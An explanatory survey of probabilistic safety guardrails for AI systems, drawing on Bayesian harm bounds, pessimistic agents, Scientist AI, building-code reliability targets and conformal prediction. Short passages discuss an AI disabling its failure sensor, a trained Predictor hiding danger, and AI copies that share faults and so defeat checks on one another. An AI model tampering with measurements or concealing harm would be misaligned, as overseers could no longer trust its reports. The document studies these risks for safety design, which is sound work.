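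Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for rules of this kind that provably do not underestimate the harm. They consider a case where several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Using the highest prediction of harm from any theory never underestimates the harm, while a majority vote can if the correct theory is outvoted. Real theories are not equally plausible, so they also take each theory's posterior weight into account.

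Its simplest rule is for observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Let $w(\tau)$ be the posterior weight of hypothesis $\tau$ and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm it gives for the proposed action. The system finds the hypothesis with the largest product,

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\, w(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

and refuses the action if $h(\tilde\tau)$ is above the limit. With enough data, the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ will have the largest weight, and then

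$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ shows that $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least the true probability of harm.

For the transformer, this rule uses the worn-insulation hypothesis for the plans to charge 40 and 20 cars, which gives estimates of 8% and 3%, and the loose-connection hypothesis for the plan to charge ten, which gives 5%. It therefore rejects all three plans, even though the hypothesis that the transformer is healthy has 80% of the weight.

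The theorem does not give the amount of data needed. On average, each observation multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis against a rival by a factor that depends on how much their predictions differ. If the only evidence were whether a healthy transformer survived nights with all 40 cars charging, it would take about 285 nights to reduce the odds of the dusty-fins hypothesis against the true one by a factor of 100. The system also could not collect this evidence while it refused to charge the cars. Temperature readings could distinguish the hypotheses much sooner.

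### When observations depend on earlier actions

An AI system's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so the posterior may never settle on the true hypothesis. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. They compare the inverse of that weight to a share price that does not rise on average. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever rising 20-fold, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it when it did.

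One bound that follows from this is the largest value of $w(\tau)h(\tau)$ divided by the product of $\delta$ and the true hypothesis's prior weight. It is often vacuous because it exceeds 100%. For example, if the weights in the first table are the priors, the loose connection is the true hypothesis and $\delta$ is 5%, the bound on the chance of failure with 40 cars is 640%.

A tighter bound uses a cut-off $\alpha$. The system ranks the hypotheses by weight and retains one if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the truth's prior weight is $p^*$, then with probability at least

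$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{p^*},$$

the truth stays among the retained hypotheses forever, so the worst case over them is never below the true probability of harm. For the transformer, this rule initially retains the same hypotheses as the simple cut-off. The last four columns show the guaranteed probability that the bound always holds, depending on which hypothesis is true.

| $\alpha$ | Most cars it may charge at first | Healthy | Dusty fins | Worn insulation | Loose connection |
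|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 75% | none | none | none |
| 0.1 | 20 | 88% | 33% | none | none |
| 0.02 | 10 | 98% | 87% | 50% | none |
| 0.005 | 0 | 99% | 97% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

Lowering $\alpha$ makes the bound more likely to hold but also looser, so fewer plans pass. Since the designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, $\alpha$ has to be low enough for the least probable hypothesis that the guarantee should cover. To be 95% sure of covering a loose connection, the designer has to set $\alpha$ 20 times lower than the level at which the last useful plan fails. Even if the transformer is healthy, the loose connection's weight must then fall from 1% to below 0.05% before the system can charge ten cars.

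All of these results assume that the true hypothesis has nonzero prior weight. Data cannot raise the weight of a hypothesis that the designer left out.

Retaining improbable hypotheses can also protect the system's measurements. Suppose one hypothesis defines harm as a transformer failure and another defines it as a recorded failure. While the failure sensor works, both predict the same data, so more data cannot show which is correct. If the system retains both, it has to consider the true definition when deciding whether to disable the sensor, and it can refuse if tampering is harmful under that definition.

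### A slot machine that explodes

To see how much the rules reduce usefulness, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features are valuable. An arm's average payout equals the number of valuable features it has, and individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and updates them after each play.

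The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to the best arm's expected payout. The arms that pay best are therefore also the most dangerous. A run lasts up to 25 plays and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers compared the two rules with a guardrail that used the average harm and one that was given the true hypothesis. They used 10,000 runs and tried several limits on the estimated chance of an explosion.

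With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. This happened even with looser limits, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the danger. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything. The agent then earned more up to a point, but with a 10% limit, explosions often came early enough to reduce its earnings. Intermediate values performed much like the average. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as cautious as a low $\alpha$. The paper plots the average rewards without listing them, so it shows the direction of the loss but not its exact size.

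The limit on risk per action also had to be low. With the 10% limit, the machine often exploded even when the guardrail used the true hypothesis, since taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

Because each of the 1,024 hypotheses has the same prior weight, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, and the agent earned little at values that low. In practice, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, partly because the results include easier cases. For arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger.

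The simulation was small enough to calculate every weight exactly, and the truth was always among the hypotheses. The Alignment Forum post on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* acknowledges that obtaining a Bayesian oracle for realistic problems is the hard part. Overcaution can arise because a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from safe actions. The paper leaves open how to limit this, but suggests that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

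### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already studied an agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The designers do not have to define harm. The agent maximises reward, and a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. The agent takes the most probable world models, in order, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set, as a planner for a robust Markov decision process does. With the four transformer hypotheses, the agent would guard against two at $\beta = 0.9$, three at 0.97 and all four at 0.99.

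A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. At each step, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that reward is zero.

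Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. These results hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the mentor has to help. They also assume that the true world is among the agent's models.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$, consider a copy of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. If the agent's set of models is rich enough, it includes this copy. Until $E$ happens, the copy predicts exactly the same observations as the true model, so experience cannot reduce its weight relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to keep considering the copy, any action that would cause $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else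 or defer to the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the copy's prior weight. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999999.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A $\beta$ high enough to prevent the first transformer fire will also prevent the first successful night with 40 cars charging, if the copy for that event has at least as much prior weight. As with Stern and Juba's planner, somebody else has to take the risk first, and the agent can start charging all 40 cars once the mentor has done so.

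The agent can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, for any $\beta$. They also expect that an agent with $\beta$ at 99% would modestly outperform people in complex settings, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% certain. That argument is informal, and the safety theorem may need a far higher $\beta$. The agent's calculations would also be intractable except with very simple sets of models.

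### Would a million hypotheses leave anything to do?

A commenter in the online forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper on guaranteed safe AI asked how a system that is conservative over a million models could ever do anything. Skalse, a coauthor, replied that hypotheses can disagree about almost everything and still agree on the facts that matter. If someone picks a building at random, any particular floor plan may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

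The transformer example supports part of this reply, since it shows that the number of hypotheses is not a problem in itself. Suppose the modeller splits the healthy transformer into a million versions that differ only in details irrelevant to its temperature. All of them predict a 0.01% chance of failure with ten cars, so taking the worst case over them removes nothing.

The objection applies when even one retained hypothesis predicts harm. Hypotheses with 99% of the weight predict that charging ten cars is safe, which is the kind of near-certainty Skalse describes. But the worst-case rule requires every retained hypothesis to predict safety, so the loose-connection hypothesis blocks the plan at any cut-off of 1% or lower. A larger collection of hypotheses is more likely to contain such an exception. Skalse's reply therefore works for a system that uses the average, or one whose cut-off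 excludes the exceptions.

Splitting hypotheses can also change which ones fall below the cut-off. Suppose the modeller divides the first three hypotheses into 990 detailed versions with a weight of 0.1% each and leaves the loose connection at 1%, making it the most probable single hypothesis. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, Bengio and colleagues' rule keeps it and only 40 of the others, so the ten-car plan now fails, although the evidence hasn't changed. If the modeller instead divides only the loose connection into 100 versions, the rule excludes all of them at $\alpha = 0.005$, and the plan that failed before the split now passes.

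Cohen and Hutter's rule has the first problem but avoids the second, because it never ignores a total weight of more than $1-\beta$, however finely the modeller divides that weight among hypotheses. Grouping hypotheses by the harm they predict before applying the cut-off would avoid both problems. This would apply Skalse's point about partial agreement in practice, and Bengio and colleagues list bounds that need only partial explanations as an open problem.

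A comment in the same discussion argues that caution adds little unless the model already predicts well. If none of the hypotheses can distinguish a hidden security flaw from safe code, the system can avoid the flaw only by refusing to run any code.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's later work puts less emphasis on the worst hypothesis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents Scientist AI, a system intended to explain and predict the world without having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a Predictor trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements, including statements about harm. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm. If the answer or action would raise the log-odds of harm too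 far above those of abstaining, the system withholds it and can switch to a safe fallback.

Since a posterior probability averages over hypotheses, one improbable hypothesis can no longer block an action by itself. The designer sets the level of caution by choosing the threshold and adding margins for errors in the Predictor's estimates. For example, a threshold might let an action multiply the odds of harm by at most ten. If the transformer has a 0.1% chance of failing with no cars charging, the threshold allows any plan that keeps that chance just under 1%. Charging all 40 cars is then acceptable, since it raises the chance to 0.90%. But if the chance is already 2% with no cars charging, the same threshold allows it to rise to 17%. A relative limit therefore allows a larger increase in risk when the situation is already dangerous.

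The paper's main theorem is about whether training could produce a Predictor that hides danger. It groups possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective and gives the bound

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, because hiding serious harm takes many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. It does not measure either number for a working system.

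The theorem also measures safety against the posterior, not the real world, so it does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the transformer has a loose connection but the data give that hypothesis a weight of only 1%, even an honest Predictor will report a 0.90% chance of failure for charging all 40 cars, when the true chance is 20%.

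## Safety factors and target failure probabilities

The guardrail in Scientist AI needs a threshold for the probability of harm, like the 1% limit for the street's transformer. Structural engineers have had to choose such thresholds for buildings and bridges. They first set safety margins by rules of thumb, and now calculate many of them to achieve a chosen probability of failure, called the target failure probability.

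### From rules of thumb to an index

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designer expects. Traditionally, engineers applied it by keeping the calculated stress below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos and two other engineers describe this practice in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a US National Bureau of Standards report. The fraction was about two-thirds for some steel beams and a fifth to a quarter for timber, depending on how variable engineers felt each material was.

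Limiting stress to a fixed fraction of a material's strength can leave little margin when loads partly cancel. Suppose a tower's weight compresses its wall by 400 pounds per square inch, and the design wind pulls one side upwards with 500, leaving a tension of 100. If the wall can take a tension of 200, the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20% higher pulls with 600, which raises the tension to the wall's limit of 200. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

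The reliability index takes account of how uncertain the strength and the load are. Suppose the capacity of the power line to the hospital has a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 10, and the highest load it will meet has a mean of 60 MW and a standard deviation of 5. The index divides the average gap between strength $R$ and load $Q$ by the standard deviation of that gap:

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}} = \frac{100 - 60}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 3.58.$$

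If strength and load are independent and both follow normal distributions, the failure probability is $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the line, this is about 1.7 in 10,000.

The line's safety factor is 1.67. That factor would give a failure probability of 2.6% if the capacity's standard deviation were 20 MW, and about 8 in a billion if it were 5 MW.

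The engineer can also start from a target and calculate the highest mean load that meets it:

| Target index | Failure probability | Highest mean load |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 13.5 in 10,000 | 66.5 MW |
| 3.5 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 60.9 MW |
| 3.8 | 0.7 in 10,000 | 57.5 MW |
| 4.3 | 0.09 in 10,000 | 51.9 MW |

The hospital needs 60 MW, so the line can serve it at a target of 3.5 but not at 3.8. Choosing 3.5 roughly triples the permitted failure probability. Better evidence could make the lower target unnecessary. If tests reduced the standard deviation of the capacity from 10 to 9 MW without changing the mean, a target of 3.8 would allow 60.9 MW. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) similarly calculates how far a safety factor can fall when quality control makes a building material less variable.

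### Turning a target into a building code

Designers of ordinary buildings do not calculate an index. They multiply the strength by a resistance factor $\phi$, usually below 1, and each load by a load factor $\gamma$, usually above 1, and check that

$$\phi R \ge \gamma_1 Q_1 + \gamma_2 Q_2 + \dots$$

The factors come from the structure's most likely failure. For the power line at a target of 3.5, the capacity in that failure falls to 68.7 MW and the load rises from its permitted mean of 60.9 MW to the same figure. This gives $\phi = 0.687$ and $\gamma = 68.7/60.9 \approx 1.13$. A designer who applies these factors to the mean capacity and load gets the 60.9 MW limit without considering any probabilities.

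A building code needs a few safety factors that work for thousands of different designs. To find them, the National Bureau of Standards team first calculated the reliability index for structural members that met the existing American codes. Typical steel and concrete beams carrying people, furniture or snow scored between 2.5 and 3.1. A brick wall scored 7.4 if inspectors had checked the workmanship and 4.7 if they had not. A steel beam under earthquake loads in Los Angeles scored 1.5.

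The team then chose targets close to common values in designs that engineers considered satisfactory. The targets were 3.0 for gravity loads, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes, all over 50 years. The team was unsure whether wind and earthquakes really made buildings less safe. Its calculations left out some sources of strength, such as cladding that shares the load. It left the profession to debate whether to raise these targets.

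Next, the team looked for the factors that minimised

$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(R_i^{\text{target}} - R_i^{\text{code}}\bigr)^2.$$

Here $R_i^{\text{target}}$ is the strength that design $i$ needs to meet the target exactly, $R_i^{\text{code}}$ is the strength that the factors require, and $p_i$ is how common the design is. The formula penalises a beam equally for being too weak or too strong by the same amount. The team noted that code writers could penalise weakness more heavily.

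The team did not take every factor directly from the calculation. The best factor for a structure's own weight was about 1.1, but the team used 1.2 because it doubted that engineers would accept a value that low. For the weight of people and furniture, the best factor ranged from 1.38 for laminated timber beams to 4.10 for some brick walls. The team chose 1.6 for all materials and compensated through the resistance factors.

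Finally, it compared the new rules with past practice. For representative steel beams, the index ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones, though the two sets of loads were not identical. The new rules would also reject the tower. When wind and weight oppose each other, the designer multiplies the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3, which gives a tension of 290 in a wall that can take 200.

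### Two weeks of trucks

*Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges* (Nowak and Szerszen, 2000) describes a similar calibration for the American bridge code, based on about 200 bridges from different regions. Nowak and Szerszen treat the reliability indices of existing bridges as a lower bound on the safety that society accepts. The resulting target index for a girder is 3.5, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000.

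The calibration needed an estimate of the heaviest traffic a bridge would meet in 75 years. Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, explain that no reliable American data on truck weights existed at the time. The original researchers used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario, which had favoured heavy ones. They treated it as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to 75 years, a period almost 2,000 times as long. They also had to assume that maintenance would preserve each bridge's strength and that trucks would not get heavier. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, later recalculated the factors, which had relied on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s.

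A bridge can be safer than its individual girders. If a bridge collapses only when two girders both fail, and each girder has a reliability index of 3.5, the bridge's index is 5.3 if the failures are independent, but still 3.5 if the girders always fail together. Nowak and Szerszen estimate that load sharing between members typically raises the index by about 2.

### The European targets and their revision

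The Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards, set higher targets for structures whose failure would do more harm. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, gives these values:

| Consequences of failure | Index for one year | Index for 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 in 10,000 |
| Medium | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 in 10,000 |
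| High | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.09 in 10,000 |

The two indices in each row describe nearly the same level of safety. An index of 4.7 means a risk of failure of 1.3 in a million each year, which adds up to about 0.7 in 10,000 over 50 years. A target therefore needs to state the period it covers.

The second generation of the Eurocodes, which European standards bodies have been preparing for planned publication by 2026, offers each country a choice of three formulas for combining loads. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested the formulas on 810 types of design with the existing safety factors. The average 50-year reliability indices were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target of 3.8.

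The averages hide large differences between designs. Under the first formula, the index ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, so the least safe design was about 2,400 times as likely to fail as the safest, if one takes the probabilities literally. One cause is that the code uses the same factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and the load from people and furniture, although snow is harder to predict. Köhler and colleagues fitted separate factors:

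| Load | Existing factor | Refitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent weight | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| People and furniture | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

The standard deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24. They argue that such a refit could maintain the average level of safety while using materials more efficiently, because the existing factors require too much strength in some designs and too little in others. They call their factors preliminary. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that target levels were still under discussion.

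### How much safety is worth buying

Past practice shows what people have tolerated, which may be more or less safety than they would choose if they weighed its cost. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple way to do this. Let $X$ be the amount of extra strength, $C_1$ the cost of each unit, $C_f$ the cost of a failure and $n$ the number of years in service. If the annual failure probability is $p = e^{-X/a}$, the total cost is

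$$C_0 + C_1 X + n\,C_f\,e^{-X/a},$$

where $C_0$ is the cost without extra strength and $a$ the amount of strength that divides the failure probability by $e$, or about 2.7. The total is lowest when

$$p = \frac{a\,C_1}{n\,C_f}.$$

Suppose each extra megawatt of capacity on the power line costs £10,000, $a$ is 3 MW, and the line will serve for 50 years. If a failure costs £60 million, the best annual failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If a failure costs £600 million, the best probability is 1 in a million, and reaching it takes only about 7 MW more capacity, or £70,000. Reducing the risk further can therefore be cheap if the failure probability does fall this fast as capacity is added.

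The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group, uses cost-benefit analysis to recommend annual targets. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these indices and approximate failure probabilities:

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
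| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

An ordinary office building has a target reliability index of 4.2. The Eurocode target for medium consequences is 4.7, which permits about a tenth of the failure probability. Even specialists using similar methods can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the acceptable probability of failure.

The JCSS recommends a lower target when loads or strengths are very uncertain, as they are in earthquakes, because meeting a high one would be too expensive. On the power line, for example, a target of 3.8 would limit the mean load to 22 MW if the standard deviation of the capacity were 20 MW. Lowering the target may be acceptable for a building whose failure does limited damage, but for a poorly understood AI system it would permit more risk because the designers knew less. The JCSS recommends a separate cost-benefit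 analysis when construction and failure together would cost more than ten times as much as construction alone and the absolute loss would also be large. It adds that the right decision may be not to build at all.

### What the probabilities leave out

The power line's failure probability depends on the shapes of the distributions, which the engineer may have little evidence for. In this table, the means and standard deviations are the same in every row:

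| Assumed distributions | Failure probability | Equivalent index |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 1.7 in 10,000 | 3.58 |
| Both lognormal | 0.4 in 10,000 | 3.92 |
| Normal capacity, Gumbel load | 5 in 10,000 | 3.29 |

Engineers often use a lognormal distribution for the strength of steel and a Gumbel distribution for the highest wind in a year. The hospital's load passes only in the second row with a target of 3.8, but it passes in the first two rows with a target of 3.5. The choice depends on rare values of the load and capacity, which ordinary measurements seldom include.

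For this reason, the National Bureau of Standards team calls such a probability "notional" and uses it only to compare designs. The comparison still works when the calculation misjudges rare events, as long as the error is similar for old and new designs. A new beam with the same index as thousands of satisfactory old ones is then probably about as safe as they are, whatever the true failure probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee of safety, which requires the probability itself to be accurate.

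The calculations also mostly omit gross human error. JCSS targets apply to structures as designed, not as built. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone installed the wrong cable on the power line, and a line with that cable has a 10% chance of failing, this adds 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability, which is more than a target reliability index of 3.8 permits in total. The Eurocodes address such mistakes with a separate rule for robustness. According to the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, this rule requires that an error, explosion or impact not cause damage out of proportion to the original event.

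Observed failures provide only a rough check. Even if no structure failed, confirming a 50-year reliability index of 3.8 with 95% confidence would take about 41,000 independent 50-year histories. Köhler and colleagues note that European countries have used different formulas for about 20 years with no reports of higher failure rates as a result. But lowering the index from 3.74 to 3.48 raises the expected number of failures over 50 years from 0.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 structures, which would be hard to notice.

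According to the magazine Aspire (2008), engineers have plenty of data on the strength of individual bridge members but little on failures of whole bridges. Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono (2003) studied just over 500 failures of American bridges between 1989 and 2000. With nearly 600,000 bridges in the country, that is a failure rate of roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.5% over 75 years. This is more than 20 times the nominal figure for a girder, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the bridges were decades old, and floods caused about half of the failures, while the girder calculation covers the bridge's own weight and its traffic.

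Calculated probabilities can also be too high. Taken literally, the American target for wind would mean that about 1 in 160 members reaches its limit within 50 years, but the National Bureau of Standards team saw no sign of such problems in existing buildings.

### What a new AI application lacks

Engineers can calibrate a building code because they have long records on many similar structures. For an AI system that controls a power grid, they could set some margins the same way, because operators have measured line capacities, weather and daily demand for years. But nobody has decades of records on how a grid behaves under a highly capable AI controller. Designers also lack a large set of earlier controllers that people have found safe enough, so they cannot set a target failure probability by measuring the risk society already accepts.

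The methods also assume that loads do not depend on where a structure is weak. This holds for trucks crossing a bridge, but an attacker might seek out the weakest girder. Nowak's *Reliability-based Calibration of Bridge Design Codes* lists vandalism and terrorist attacks among the threats to structures. Data on past traffic is of little use for estimating how likely these are.

For example, an attacker who controls large appliances could wait for a hot, still afternoon, when the power line can carry only 70 MW, and then raise the load from 60 to 75 MW. The index of 3.58 assumes that low capacity and high load are independent, so it greatly understates the chance that both occur when someone is trying to combine them. An AI planner that exploits errors in its model could cause the same problem without intending harm.

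Copies of one AI system may also share the same faults. If an operator checks one copy with another, the two may be like girders that always fail together, in which case the check adds almost nothing to the index.

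## Setting safety margins from data

The calculated failure probability of the hospital's power line ranged from 0.4 to 5 in 10,000, depending on the distributions the engineer assumed. Some methods take the margin directly from recorded cases, without assuming the shape of the distribution. They need enough records, and new cases have to resemble the old ones.

The usual aim is to satisfy a chance constraint, which lets a plan break a rule with a small probability. Let $x$ be the plan, $\omega$ the uncertain conditions it will meet, and $g(x,\omega)$ a function that is positive when the plan breaks the rule. The constraint is then

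$$P\{g(x,\omega) \le 0\} \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The street's 1% limit on overloading the transformer is a chance constraint with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The planner could check it exactly given the distribution of $\omega$, but it usually has only samples.

### Planning for recorded cases

In the 2000s, Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed the scenario approach, in which the planner collects $N$ independent cases and looks for the best plan that obeys the rule in all of them. Suppose an electricity company sets the charging power for ten streets that share several cables. It has records of all other demand on $N$ nights and wants to deliver as much power as possible without overloading any cable on any of those nights.

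A plan that works on every recorded night may still fail on a new one. Let $V$ be the probability that it does, and $d$ the number of decision variables. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the standard bound, which without discarded cases is

$$P\{V > \epsilon\} \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

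The left-hand side is the probability that the records were unrepresentative enough to produce a plan that fails too often. With ten variables and a 1% limit on violations, the bound first falls below one in a million at 3,260 nights.

| Decision variables | Violation limit | Chance of a misleading sample | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,260 |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in a million | 3,260 |
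| 100 | 1% | 1 in a million | about 15,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in a million | about 32,700 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra cases, but a violation limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. Even 3,260 nights is almost nine years of records, and consecutive nights are not really independent because they share the same weather. The company could draw the cases from a simulator instead, but the guarantee would then hold only for simulated nights.

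The bound also requires $g$ to be convex in $x$ for every fixed case, so if two plans obey the rule on some night, any mixture of them does too. Convexity holds for the cables because each cable's load is a sum of the streets' charging powers. It fails for a robot that can pass a person on the left or the right, since the path halfway between goes through the person. The theory also assumes that at least one plan obeys the rule in every recorded case and that exactly one of those plans is best. However, Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012) point out in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* that the original chance constraint does not have to define a convex problem.

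Convexity ensures that at most $d$ of the recorded nights determine the plan, and removing any other night leaves it unchanged. The old plan can fail on the new night only if that night would be one of the $d$ or fewer that determine the plan once it is added to the records. Each of the $N+1$ nights is equally likely to be the new one, so the average chance of failure is at most $d/(N+1)$, or about 0.3% for the ten streets.

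One freak night can force the company to plan for very little charging. The company can discard such nights if it collects more data. If it removes the ten nights that determine the plan and then solves the problem again, it needs about 4,870 nights for the same guarantee.

### Margins from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin around the output of any prediction method, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. Suppose a model predicts the transformer's peak temperature each night. The designer proceeds as follows:

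1. Collect $n$ nights that played no part in training the model, and record how far the actual peak rose above the prediction on each.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and take the $k$th smallest error, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add that error to every new prediction as a margin.

With 99 nights and a failure rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4 degrees and the transformer's limit is 60, the verifier passes plans whose predicted peak is at most 56.

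If the new night resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the recorded errors. The formula uses $n+1$ instead of $n$ because the ranking includes the new night. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. A poor model has larger errors and so gets a larger margin, which makes it less useful, but the guarantee still holds.

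O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this procedure is a scenario problem with one decision variable, the margin, in which the planner discards the largest errors.

The 5% is an average over all nights. Suppose one night in ten is hot, and the margin is large enough on 99% of the other nights. The margin can then be too small on 41% of hot nights and still meet the 5% limit overall. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that it is generally impossible to guarantee the same coverage (the share of outcomes that stay within the margin) under every condition.

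### Too few cases for rare failures

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, then $k$ is larger than $n$, so there is no $k$th recorded error to use and the method sets the margin to infinity. The guarantee still holds, but only vacuously, because no plan leaves an infinite margin below the limit. A finite margin at a failure rate of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest recorded error.

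A margin based on one extreme error also depends heavily on which cases happen to be sampled. With 999 cases, the true failure rate will be above 0.1% for about 37% of possible calibration sets, and above 0.3% for 5% of them. The method guarantees only that the rate averages 0.1% across all such sets. To be 95% confident that a particular margin keeps the failure rate at or below 0.1%, the designer needs 2,995 cases.

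Pasche and colleagues get a finite margin from fewer cases by extrapolating. They fit the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve from extreme value theory, to the largest errors and use it to estimate errors larger than any on record. Because the fit can underestimate these, they take the upper end of a confidence interval as the margin. They apply the method to flood forecasts, where ordinary conformal margins were either infinite or too small. The guarantee now depends on the largest errors following the fitted curve. This is a milder assumption than specifying the whole distribution, but it still concerns unrecorded events.

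### Twenty steps

A plan with many steps gives the prediction many chances to be wrong. The simplest solution is to divide the permitted failure rate equally among the steps. If the total is 5% and the plan has 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the chance of an error in at least one step is at most the sum, 5%. Each step then needs at least 399 calibration cases, instead of the 19 needed for a single prediction at 5%. If the total is 0.1%, each step needs at least 19,999.

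*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland et al., 2022) used this approach for a robot moving among three simulated pedestrians. With 2,000 calibration runs, dividing the 5% by 20 meant using the fifth-largest error at each step as the margin, instead of the 100th-largest. The pedestrians stayed within the margins at every step in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, although the target was 95%. Adding up the risks ignores that errors cluster, since a prediction that is wrong at step 15 is probably also wrong at step 16.

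In a second test, a simulated car had to cross a junction with four pedestrians. The margins left no feasible route when the car had to plan the full 30 seconds in advance. When it instead replanned every half-second and looked five seconds ahead, it broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. This is well within the 5% limit, but the guarantee does not strictly apply, because the researchers calibrated the margins for 30 steps instead of the full 60 and let the planner relax the safety distance when it had no other feasible plan.

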